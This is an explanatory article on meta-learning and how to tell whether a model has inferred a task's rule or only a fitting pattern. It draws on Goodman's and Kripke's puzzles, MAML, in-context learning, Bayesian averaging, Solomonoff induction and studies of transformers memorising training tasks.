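# Learning the rule behind a task: meta-learning, rule inference and how to test for it

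## What does it mean to learn a rule rather than answers?

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Researchers use it to build models that can correctly answer new cases of an unfamiliar problem after seeing a few solved ones. A model may get the answers right because it has stored them, because it matches each new case to the most similar old one, or because it has worked out the rule that produced them. All three methods can give the same answers on the cases someone checks but different answers on untested cases.

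A task is one problem with its own hidden rule. The model sees a few solved cases, called support examples, and must then answer new cases, called queries. A rule is a finite procedure that fixes the right answer for every case of the task, seen or unseen. A pattern fits the cases seen so far but gives wrong answers on other cases of the task.

### Three points and too many rules

Suppose the support examples are the number pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9), and the query asks for the output at x = 100. A model that has stored the pairs in a table has no answer, because 100 is not in the table. Nearest-neighbour matching, which copies the output of the closest known input, gives 9, the output for x = 4. The rule 2x + 1 gives 201.

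Most people would choose 201, but the examples do not force that choice. Consider this formula:

2x + 1 + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4)

The product at the end is zero when x is 1, 2 or 4, so the formula fits all three points exactly. At x = 100 the product is 99 × 98 × 96 = 931,392, and the formula gives 931,593. Multiplying the product by any constant gives another formula that fits, so there are infinitely many. A fourth example at x = 3 would help a little, because the straight line gives 7 there and the cubic gives 5. But if the example is (3, 7), adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) to the line gives a formula that fits all four points. Which formula is the rule depends on how the task was set. If the person who set it used the cubic, then the cubic is the rule, and 2x + 1 is a pattern that happened to fit.

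Philosophers call this underdetermination. To get from three points to one answer, a learner needs a preference among rules, which machine learning researchers call an inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) starts from the premise that deductive logic forces no relationship between seen and unseen data, so every prediction depends on some assumption about the structure of the data. David Wolpert developed the No Free Lunch theorems in the 1990s, and Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues summarise them in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) as showing that no learning algorithm is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. A preference for straight lines therefore helps only when enough of the problems a learner faces involve straight lines.

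The preference can be hard or soft. A program that can represent only straight lines has to answer 201. Large neural networks can also represent the cubic. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, argues that for these networks, the hard limits on what they can represent matter less than the soft constraints within those limits.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form in the 1950s. Goodman (1983), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, supposes that all emeralds examined before some time t have been green. He defines a thing as "grue" if it was examined before t and is green, or if it was not examined before t and is blue. The emeralds examined so far therefore fit both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, but the first predicts that the next emerald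 will be green and the second that it will be blue. David Hume had traced predictions to the habit of expecting past regularities to continue, and Goodman objected that Hume did not specify which regularities. "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," he wrote. He pointed out that every word his audience had heard so far came before the last sentence of the lecture, but nobody expected that to be true of every word still to come.

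Whether "green" is a simpler hypothesis than "grue", or 2x + 1 a simpler rule than the cubic, depends on the language used to state them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates this with a version of grue that has a date in it. An English speaker needs to mention 1 January 2030 to describe emeralds that are green until then and blue afterwards. A speaker whose basic colour words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" can just say "all emeralds are grue", but needs the date to describe emeralds that stay green. Similarly, in a notation where the basic symbol g(x) stands for the cubic formula above, the cubic is very short, and the straight line becomes g(x) − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 4). Preferring simple rules may still be a sensible policy, but somebody has to choose the language in which to measure simplicity, and that choice largely determines which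 rule counts as simplest.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, argues that a real solution must do more than deal with grue. It must explain why scientists treat some models as legitimate and dismiss others that the data support equally well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses the riddle as a practical problem for neural networks. On its account, people find greenness salient because recognising green things, unlike grue things, was useful to their ancestors. Deep networks have no such history, and some of the features they detect are incomprehensible to humans. A network could therefore learn a regularity that no person would have thought of, and its answers might look normal until somebody tested a case where that regularity and the expected one give different answers.

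### Training over many tasks

The preference has to come from outside the examples of a single task. A programmer can write it in by hand, for instance by allowing only straight lines, while meta-learning draws it from other tasks. Binz and colleagues adopt a definition in which a meta-learning algorithm uses its experience to change a learning algorithm, so that the changed version learns better from additional experience than the original.

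The set-up begins with a task distribution, p(T), which is a family of tasks together with the probability of drawing each one. "Straight lines y = ax + b, with a and b picked at random between −5 and 5" is a task distribution, and y = 2x + 1 is one task in it. Training over many such tasks is called meta-training. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), an early paper on recognising images from very few examples, calls each round an "episode". In each episode, the training program picks a set of categories, such as cats and dogs, and draws a few labelled pictures of them as the support set. It then draws separate cat and dog pictures as queries. The network labels the queries using the support set, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

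The objective has the same shape in most of this work. With "loss" as a number that measures how wrong the answers are, and θ for the network's weights, it is:

minimise over θ the average, across tasks T drawn from p(T), of loss(queries of T | support examples of T, θ)

The queries must be separate from the support examples so that a model that only memorized the support examples would do badly. But the objective rewards correct answers to queries however the model arrives at them, so experiments are needed to determine whether the model has learned the rule or only a pattern that works well.

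Methods differ in how the model takes in the support examples. One approach is to change the weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the standard method of this kind, MAML. It looks for a single set of starting weights θ from which the model can learn any task in the family quickly. For each sampled task, the program measures the loss S(θ) on the support examples and takes a gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

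θ′ = θ − α∇S(θ)

Here ∇S(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and α sets the size of the step. The adapted weights θ′ serve this one task. The program then measures the loss Q(θ′) on the task's queries, adds up these losses over a batch of tasks, and moves the starting point:

θ ← θ − β∇ΣQ(θ′)

where β is another step size. The slopes in this update are those with respect to θ, although the losses come from θ′, so the calculation involves a gradient through a gradient. This is expensive. Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that leaves out the second derivatives. On MiniImagenet, an image benchmark, with five categories and one labelled picture of each, accuracy was 48.1% with the shortcut and 48.7% without it, and the network computation ran about a third faster.

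Their simplest experiment suggests what the starting weights contain. Each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the curve from five, ten or twenty points. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network on all the waves at once and then fine-tuned it on the points. It failed because different waves have different outputs for the same input. The MAML network adapted well from five points, and could infer the curve in one half of the range even when all the points lay in the other. Finn and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the periodic nature of the sine wave. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because they drew the training and test inputs from the same interval, −5 to 5, which covers little more than one and a half periods. A network that had learned only what sine waves look like on that interval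 would do just as well. Testing the network far outside the interval, at x = 100 for example, would distinguish between the two explanations.

The other main approach, in-context learning, keeps the weights fixed after meta-training. The network receives the support examples as input along with the query, and it adapts through its activations, the temporary values it computes while producing an output. Devlin, Bunel and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Program Meta-Induction*, tried this with Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. Their network received five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after a hidden program ran, and had to predict what the same program would do to a new grid. Meta-training had covered a million other programs with six examples each. The network was never given the text of a program, and it took no gradient steps on the new task.

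Devlin and colleagues compared reading examples in context with adapting by gradient steps, using ordinary fine-tuning rather than MAML. Reading in context did best with fewer than ten examples. Fine-tuning did best with a thousand or more, because the in-context network's accuracy stayed flat as the number of examples grew. In between, combining the two by fine-tuning the meta-trained network on the new task did best. They used only 25 test tasks, so these crossover points are rough.

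Large language models learn in context even though no one designed a task distribution for them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes tests in which the model typically received 10 to 100 solved examples in its input. Its training on ordinary text had served as meta-training. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose faster with model size when the input included solved examples than when it included none.

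All these systems learn in two ways that are easy to confuse. The outer loop learns how to infer by changing the weights over many tasks. The inner loop works within one task and infers that task's rule, or something that serves the same purpose. In MAML the inner loop is the step from θ to θ′, and in an in-context learner it is a pass through the network. An untrained in-context learner has no working inner loop. Binz and colleagues remark that a network with random weights is, strictly speaking, not a learning algorithm, since more data does not improve its predictions.

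*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner learner can also have different inductive biases from the outer one. A problem that is new to the inner loop may also be familiar to the outer loop. For example, if a network was trained on a million straight lines, the outer loop has already covered this kind of problem, but the inner loop must still work out y = 2x + 1 from the three points it has just read. When a model succeeds on a "new" task, it therefore matters whether the task was new to the outer loop or only to the inner one.

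The No Free Lunch theorems still apply. A network trained on straight lines, with a wide enough range of inputs, should answer 201 at x = 100, but one trained on cubics has no reason to, because many cubics fit the same three points. Learning which rules to prefer requires a further preference, a "meta-inductive bias". According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, neither experience nor evolution can supply this bias. In meta-learning, it is the assumption that the next task will resemble the training tasks.

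### Induction and transduction

Philosophers use "induction" for any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In work on rule learning, it has the narrower meaning of inferring a rule from the examples and then applying it to the query. Transduction means predicting the answer to the query from the examples without first inferring a rule.

*Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the inductive route as a composition of functions. The solver computes a rule r̂ = InferRule(e) from a set of examples e. For a new case c, it then computes Re(f(c), r̂), where f extracts the case's abstract features and Re applies the rule to them. In the paper's example, the solver is given that 2 #op 3 is 5 and 7 #op 2 is 9, infers that the unfamiliar symbol "#op" means addition, and works out that 5 #op 4 is 9.

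The Karel network is a transductive learner in this sense, even though Devlin and colleagues call its method "program induction". MAML is harder to classify because its adapted weights determine an answer for every possible input before any query arrives, much as a rule does, but nobody can read a rule from them.

An explicit rule has the advantage of being testable. A programmer can run 2x + 1 on the support examples and discard it if it gets one wrong, but cannot check a bare answer of 201 this way. Transduction has the advantage of not needing a language for writing the rule. Devlin and colleagues imagine a user who teaches a drone by example to fly around the edge of a forest and photograph any deer it meets, a task that might be difficult to express as a program. Researchers have since compared the two approaches on the same problems. A learner can also avoid choosing a single rule by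 averaging the answers of many candidate rules.

### What "having the rule" can mean

If a model answers 201 for the input 100, saying that it "has the rule" can mean several things. It can mean only that the model's answers match the rule over a wide range of inputs. It can mean that the model can state the rule or use it in another way, such as finding the input whose output is 21. Or it can mean that the computation inside the network doubles the number and adds one.

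Any of these can be true without the others. A table of the first thousand values gives the rule's answers up to x = 1,000 and none beyond that. A pupil can recite "double it and add one" and still get the arithmetic wrong. A network might get every answer right by computing (x + 1)² − x², which equals 2x + 1 for every x. Because the two procedures always give the same answer, no number of queries would reveal which one the network uses, and somebody would have to examine its internal computation to find out.

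Linguists and psychologists draw a related distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion, and competence, which is the knowledge or ability behind it. An adult who knows how to add will sometimes slip on a long column of figures, so a wrong answer does not prove that the competence is missing. Right answers do not prove competence either, since, as Ma and colleagues note, a model can reach high accuracy by memorising pairs of inputs and outputs or by exploiting superficial correlations. They add that such a model fails when the same problem is written in different symbols.

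Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an extreme version of this difficulty, in which a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition of another operation, "quus", which equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. When the person now answers 125 to "68 + 57", a sceptic objects that they had meant quus all along and that the right answer is 5. The person has only a finite number of past examples, and Kripke asks, "who is to say what function this was?" (quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*). Goodman asks which hypothesis the evidence supports, whereas Kripke's sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and asks what fact makes it true that they were following one rule and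 not the other.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the sceptic's objections to the view that a person's rule is fixed by how they are disposed to answer, including on sums they have never met. At least two of these objections also apply to models. The first is that dispositions are finite too. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to add in a lifetime, so a rule that differs from addition only for such numbers fits every answer the person would ever give. The second is that if a person's rule is simply whatever their answers conform to, someone who regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6" is following some other rule perfectly, although we would like to say they are adding badly.

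Anyone who judges a network by its answers alone runs into the same problem. In meta-learning experiments, the researchers usually wrote the task's rule themselves, so unlike Kripke's sceptic, they know which answers are correct and can tell that the network got a forty-digit sum wrong. But a count of right and wrong answers can't show whether the network made a mistake while adding or was following a different rule from the beginning.

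## Can a learner predict well without settling on a rule?

A learner can answer without picking one rule by averaging the answers of every rule that fits the examples, weighted by each rule's probability. The number game illustrates this. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum devised it in the late 1990s to study how people generalise from a few examples.

A program secretly picks a rule about the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It then shows examples, drawn at random from the numbers that fit, and the learner judges whether other numbers fit too. Suppose only two rules are possible and they start out equally probable. "Powers of two" covers six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and "even" covers fifty. The first example is 16, which has a one in six chance of being drawn under "powers of two" and a one in fifty chance under "even". The odds are therefore 50 to 6, or about 8.3 to 1, in favour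 of "powers of two". The number 10 fits only if the rule is "even", so the learner gives it a probability of 6/56, or about 0.11. It gives 32 a probability of 1, because both rules include it.

Now the program shows 8, 2 and 64 as well. Each example multiplies the odds by 8.3 again, which brings them to about 4,800 to 1, and the probability of 10 falls to about 0.0002. The learner is still only averaging, with a tiny weight on "even", but anyone who saw only its answers would think it had worked out the rule. If the next example were 10, that would rule out "powers of two", and the learner would predict from "even" instead.

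For a query x, a possible answer y and support examples D, the average is:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, r) p(r | D), summed over all rules r

This is the posterior predictive. Here p(y | x, r) is the probability of the answer if r is the rule, and p(r | D), the posterior, is the probability of the rule given the examples. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to p(D | r) p(r), where the prior p(r) is the rule's probability before any examples.

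### Why log loss leads to averaging

The learner above used Bayes' theorem explicitly. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why meta-training pushes a network towards the same forecasts even though nobody programs the theorem into it. The argument depends on the network's log loss. The network gives a probability to each possible answer, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the right one. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

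Suppose a network meta-trains on the two-rule game with one example per task, and 600 of the tasks have 10 as the query. About 300 use each rule. The example is 16 in about 50 of the "powers of two" tasks (a sixth of 300) and in about 6 of the "even" tasks (a fiftieth of 300). The network receives the same input in all 56 tasks, so it cannot tell which rule is behind it. The right answer is "yes" in the 6 "even" tasks and "no" in the 50 "powers of two" tasks. Counting these answers gives a "yes" share of 6/56, which is the posterior predictive.

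If the network gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss over these cases is:

−(6/56) log q − (50/56) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives q = 6/56. An overconfident network that answers 0.01 has an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.34 for one that answers 0.107. The same reasoning applies to every other combination of examples and query. The average log loss is the entropy of the true answer frequencies, which the network cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from those frequencies. The divergence is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the posterior predictive is the only forecast that reaches the minimum.

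Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit them. The computationally intensive inference happens during meta-training, and at test time the network produces the forecast in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference.

Binz and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument, in which a biologist measures three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm. The hidden rule is the species' mean length. Mean lengths vary across species around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The three insects average 14.3 cm, but the posterior predictive centres on about 13.8 cm because most species are smaller. A recurrent network, which reads the measurements one at a time, was trained on many simulated species and then gave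 forecasts close to the Bayesian ones.

### When the argument holds

The network must have enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, training must find it, and the test tasks must come from the training distribution. Binz and colleagues worry little about capacity, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees successful training.

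In simple cases, training comes close to Bayesian prediction. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. After h heads in n tosses, the Bayesian forecast for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a learner needs to remember only the two counts. When they plotted the network's memory states, the layout looked much like a grid of head and tail counts. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared meta-trained agents with exact Bayesian agents on prediction and gambling tasks. The two kinds of agent behaved alike, and one kind could approximately simulate the other's internal computation.

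The condition about test tasks matters even when a network seems to predict perfectly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences of zeros and ones in which the chance of the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. Context tree weighting is an exact Bayesian algorithm for predicting such sequences. The largest transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) made forecasts that almost completely overlapped with the algorithm's on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but it failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that context tree weighting works at any length. The transformer had therefore learned something that matched the algorithm at the training length but was not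 equivalent to it.

Capacity and training are also never perfect, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much prediction error this can add. Suppose a network's log loss over a whole sequence is on average η bits above the minimum. Averaged over the training distribution, its total squared prediction error is then at most about 0.7η higher than that of the exact posterior predictive. But on a single task with prior probability w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w. If η is 0.01 and the task makes up 1/10,000 of the training distribution, η/w is 100, while the exact posterior predictive's total error on that task is at most about 9.

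Their proof constructs such a case by starting with an exact predictor and finding an opening sequence that is certain in the rare task but very unlikely overall. After that opening, it replaces a long run of forecasts with coin flips. The average loss barely changes, but the predictor becomes useless on that stretch of the rare task. The construction shows that a low average loss allows this failure, though real networks may do better. Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare families of tasks a larger share of the training data, which tightens the guarantee for them.

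### Is the rule worth finding?

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised against solving a more general problem as a step towards the one posed. That advice favours transduction over induction. In the number game, a player who is asked about 10 needs an answer for only that number. The rule would give the answer for all hundred numbers, but finding it takes more evidence. After the single example 16, a player who names "powers of two" as the rule has an 11% chance of being wrong, whereas a player who gives 10 a 0.11 probability of fitting the rule has already made the best forecast available.

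Even unlimited data may not single out a rule. Ortega and colleagues note that the learner's predictions converge on those of the true rule as examples accumulate, but that its posterior over rules need not converge. For example, 2x + 1 and (x + 1)² − x² always give the same answers, so no amount of data changes their relative odds, and the learner can predict just as well without choosing between them.

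The reply to Vapnik is that people often want more from a learner than the next answer. Settling on one rule saves computation when the rule is reused, because exact averaging has to run every candidate rule for every query. A rule is also easier to check than a bare answer, and a teacher can pass it on in a few words, whereas an average over thousands of rules has no short description. Knowing the rule also helps with unusual queries. Someone who knows that the rule is "powers of two" can say whether 1,024 would fit if the game went beyond 100, or name the largest number below 50 that fits. A network trained only on yes-or-no questions about the numbers from 1 to 100 may fail at both.

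A learner can also average over rules first and settle on one later. At odds of 4,800 to 1, treating the leading rule as certain barely reduces accuracy on ordinary queries. At 8.3 to 1, a learner that assigns zero probability to 10 will be wrong about one time in nine, and its log loss in those cases is infinite.

### Simplicity and Solomonoff induction

The two-rule game becomes harder with a third rule, "powers of two except 32". This rule covers five numbers instead of six, so it makes the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 more probable than "powers of two" does, by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2. With equal priors, the learner would give 32 a probability of only about 0.33, although most people would be confident that it fits. The examples can't correct this, so the prior has to give "powers of two" more weight.

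A simplicity prior gives less weight to rules with longer descriptions. In the standard version, a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down has weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves the weight. If "except 32" takes ten extra bits, the odds against the longer rule start at 1,024 to 1 and are still nearly 500 to 1 after the four examples.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit by treating every computer program as a candidate rule. His method, Solomonoff induction, uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence x is:

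M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next symbol, the learner divides M of the extended sequence by M(x). This is again a posterior predictive, with programs in place of rules.

The main strength of Solomonoff induction, as Grau-Moya and colleagues describe it, is that it makes fewer than N mistakes and then predicts perfectly, where N is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the data. To see roughly why, suppose the learner always guesses the symbol that has more program weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−N, the true program's share, so it can halve at most N times.

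No computer can carry out this method exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will run forever. The choice of machine also brings back the problem of "grue", since a rule that is short on one machine can be long on another. Switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a long sequence but can change the answer when there are only three or four examples.

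Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate Solomonoff induction by meta-training. They generated random programs in a minimal language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. In principle, a network that minimised log loss perfectly on such data would approach Solomonoff induction as the limits on program length and running time grew. Larger networks predicted better in the experiments, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. The transformers also transferred to 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but the gain in accuracy was small. The researchers said they could not guarantee that the networks had Solomonoff induction's universality, and that random programs do not necessarily give much weight to the tasks people care about.

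In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues argue that large collections of text, code and mathematics serve a similar purpose, because so many different processes produced them. Part of their evidence comes from compression, since a model that predicts data well can also encode it in fewer bits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained on text, compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. When the researchers included it, standard compressors did better on the one-gigabyte test sets. The result suggests that the model picks up regularities in context from unfamiliar kinds of data, but it is weak evidence for anything as general as Solomonoff induction. Li and Teng's bound on the extra error of an imperfect predictor is another reason for caution, because under a simplicity prior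 it doubles with each additional bit in the length of the rule.

### What trained networks implicitly assume

Forecasts alone do not always show which rules a learner is averaging over. One learner might be certain that a coin is fair, and another that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a probability of one half on the first toss. If each learner generates a long series of tosses from its own forecasts, the first learner's series will contain about half heads, while the second's will be all heads or all tails.

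Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used this idea to recover the prior and posterior implicit in a trained transformer. They took a transformer trained on coins of every bias and gave it a sequence of 32 tosses with 5 heads. They let it continue the sequence many times and recorded the share of heads in each completed run. The spread of these shares closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. When they started from an empty sequence, they recovered the prior used in training.

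Aswadi and colleagues repeated the test on harder problems, including linear regression, where the hidden rule is a set of coefficients. For a transformer trained on only eight regression tasks, the recovered prior concentrated on those eight, and the recovered posterior matched the Bayesian one on examples from them. On examples from other regression tasks, it matched neither the posterior based on the eight training tasks nor the one based on the wider family. They don't know whether the transformer differs from both on these examples or the method fails. The method assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the network's forecasts, at least in the long run. This assumption is hard to verify.

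Large language models are harder still to test, because nobody can write down the prior behind their training text. One indirect test applies when the order of the data doesn't matter. If any Bayesian learner generates more data from its own forecasts and then reads them, its forecasts should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, which real models do not reach. This is a fair defence of the derivation, but it also means that the derivation alone cannot show that a particular language model averages over rules. Training on too few tasks can also cause departures from Bayesian behaviour.

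### Language models and people

Bayesian models have also been the best account of how people learn logical rules from examples. The leading ones search over rules built from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not". *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared them with language models on an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues had run with people in 2016. Participants saw small sets of objects that varied in size, colour and shape, and had to work out which objects an invented word such as "wudsy" described. They learned the right answers after each set. Of the 112 rules, 34 combined features of a single object ("blue or small") and 78 involved relations to other objects in the set ("same shape as a yellow object"). The language models received the same objects as text. The table gives the average accuracy on the last quarter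 of the objects, when learners had seen most of the evidence.

| Learner | Single-object rules | Relational rules |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Bayesian rule-learning model | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| Gemma-7b | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4, stating its rule first | 93.4% | 68.7% |

The Bayesian model was more accurate than people on both kinds of rule, so accuracy alone does not show which model learns as people do. Across their four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian models did. They concluded that the language models were probably not just running the Bayesian procedure, because the two made different predictions about which rules a learner infers.

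The rules that GPT-4 stated support this. By the last set, its rule for single-object problems was equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, against 82.4% for the Bayesian model's most probable rule. When the true rule was "circle or blue, but not both", GPT-4 proposed a rule that picked out circles that were either large and green or medium and yellow, and this rule fit 71% of the labels it had seen. GPT-4 found none of the relational rules, while the Bayesian model found 22.7% of them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

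GPT-4 was also less accurate when it had to state a rule before labelling the objects. Its labels for single-object problems agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, so when that rule was wrong, it usually mislabelled the objects on which the stated and true rules differed. One would expect this drop in accuracy from a learner that commits to a single rule too early. But Loo and colleagues tested each model only once on each list of objects, and asking for a rule also changed the prompt, which could account for some of the drop.

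## When does training on many tasks produce rule inference instead of memorised tasks?

Keeping the queries separate from the support examples stops a network from succeeding by storing the examples, but it can still store whole tasks in its weights because the same training tasks come up many times during meta-training. The network can then answer new queries from those tasks but fail on a new task, where it would have to infer the rule.

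### When the query gives the task away

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, showed how easily a network can memorise its training tasks. In one of their problems, each task is an object, and the network has to work out from a picture how far the object is rotated from its reference position. For a new object, the network can only work out the reference position from the support examples, which are pictures labelled with the correct angles. But with just 50 training objects, the network can recognise the object in the query picture and recall its reference position. It then gets the training queries right without the support examples and never learns to use them.

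This couldn't happen in the sine-wave experiment of Finn and colleagues, where no single function fitted all the waves. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive. When they added an input that identified each training wave, MAML stopped using the support points and did badly on new waves.

In image classification, researchers usually make tasks mutually exclusive by shuffling the labels, so that cats are category 1 in one task and category 4 in another. Yin and colleagues left the labels unshuffled on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. With 20 characters per task and one example of each, MAML's accuracy on new characters was 7.8%, compared with 5% for guessing.

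Shuffling works only when the labels are arbitrary. If a system learns to suggest prescriptions and each patient is a task, nobody can shuffle the prescriptions. For these cases, Yin and colleagues proposed a penalty called meta-regularisation. It adds random noise to the weights that take no part in adapting to the support examples, and raises the loss more when those weights still carry more information. Storing 50 reference positions in those weights therefore raises the loss more than reading one from the support examples.

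The penalty cut MAML's mean squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 2.26 and raised its accuracy on unshuffled Omniglot to 83.3%. With another meta-learning method, the penalty cut the error on new objects from 8.48 to 2.89. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, reduced that error only to 6.86.

However, a network can use its support examples without inferring a rule from them. On unshuffled MiniImagenet, with five categories and one picture of each, the penalty raised MAML's accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, but nearest-neighbour matching reached 41.1%.

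### Choosing from a list of stored tasks

Even when the query reveals nothing about the task, a network can use the support examples just to choose among stored tasks. Suppose every training task is a line through the origin with a slope of either 1 or 3, and the outputs contain noise with a variance of 0.25. A new task has a slope of 2.2, and its support examples are (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4). Neither stored line fits well, but the examples are about 3,000 times as likely under slope 3 as under slope 1. A network limited to those two slopes predicts about 30 at x = 10, where the right answer is 22, and more examples make it more confident in slope 3. A network whose prior covers all slopes, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, predicts about 21.

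Both networks compute a posterior predictive, but from different priors. Meta-training favours the network whose prior covers only slopes 1 and 3, because no other predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks. A network that predicts well on the new slope has therefore not fully minimised its training loss.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that transformers do fail to reach the minimum in this way if they train on enough tasks. Each task was a set of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. Each output was the sum of eight inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus some noise. The researchers gave the transformer up to 16 examples from a task and compared its predictions with those of a memorising predictor, which averages over the training tasks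 alone, and ridge regression, which in this set-up averages over all possible coefficients.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more data from each. With up to 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra data encouraged memorising. From 2^15 (32,768) tasks, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising predictor had a lower training loss. The researchers also tested tasks halfway between two training tasks. A transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better there than the memorising predictor, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge regression.

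The training tasks did not have to cover the space of possible tasks. Doubling the number of coefficients from 8 to 16, and then to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time, whereas the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and enlarging a small transformer raised it. Both results suggest transformers generalise partly because memorising is harder for them.

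### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this idea into a formula. They trained transformers on regression, on classification and on predicting draws from urns with different mixes of balls. In all three settings, the forecasts were usually close to those of either a memorising predictor or a generalising one, whose prior is the distribution from which the researchers drew the training tasks. They modelled the transformer's forecast as a weighted average of the two, with these log odds in favour of memorising:

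η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the other predictor's on the training tasks. ΔK^β is how much greater its complexity is, after each predictor's complexity is raised to the power β. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' forecasts.

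The memorising predictor has to contain every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks, while the generalising predictor's does not. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. The loss term grows as training continues, so the transformer may start memorising and lose its ability to handle new tasks. Researchers call this transient generalisation. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term quadruples the training needed before the transformer switches to memorising. Adding tasks also reduces ΔL, which delays the switch further.

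With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' forecasts very well, including for training lengths and numbers of tasks that the researchers had left out of the fitting. It explains less convincingly why wider networks memorise more, because it captures this only through a smaller fitted β. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a simple relationship between a predictor's complexity and how hard that predictor is for a transformer to implement.

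They disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens with many tasks. In the urn experiments, even transformers trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues saw transformers move only towards ridge regression, even when they trained small ones for four times as long. Both results could fit the formula, because the switch may take longer than any practical training run if the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

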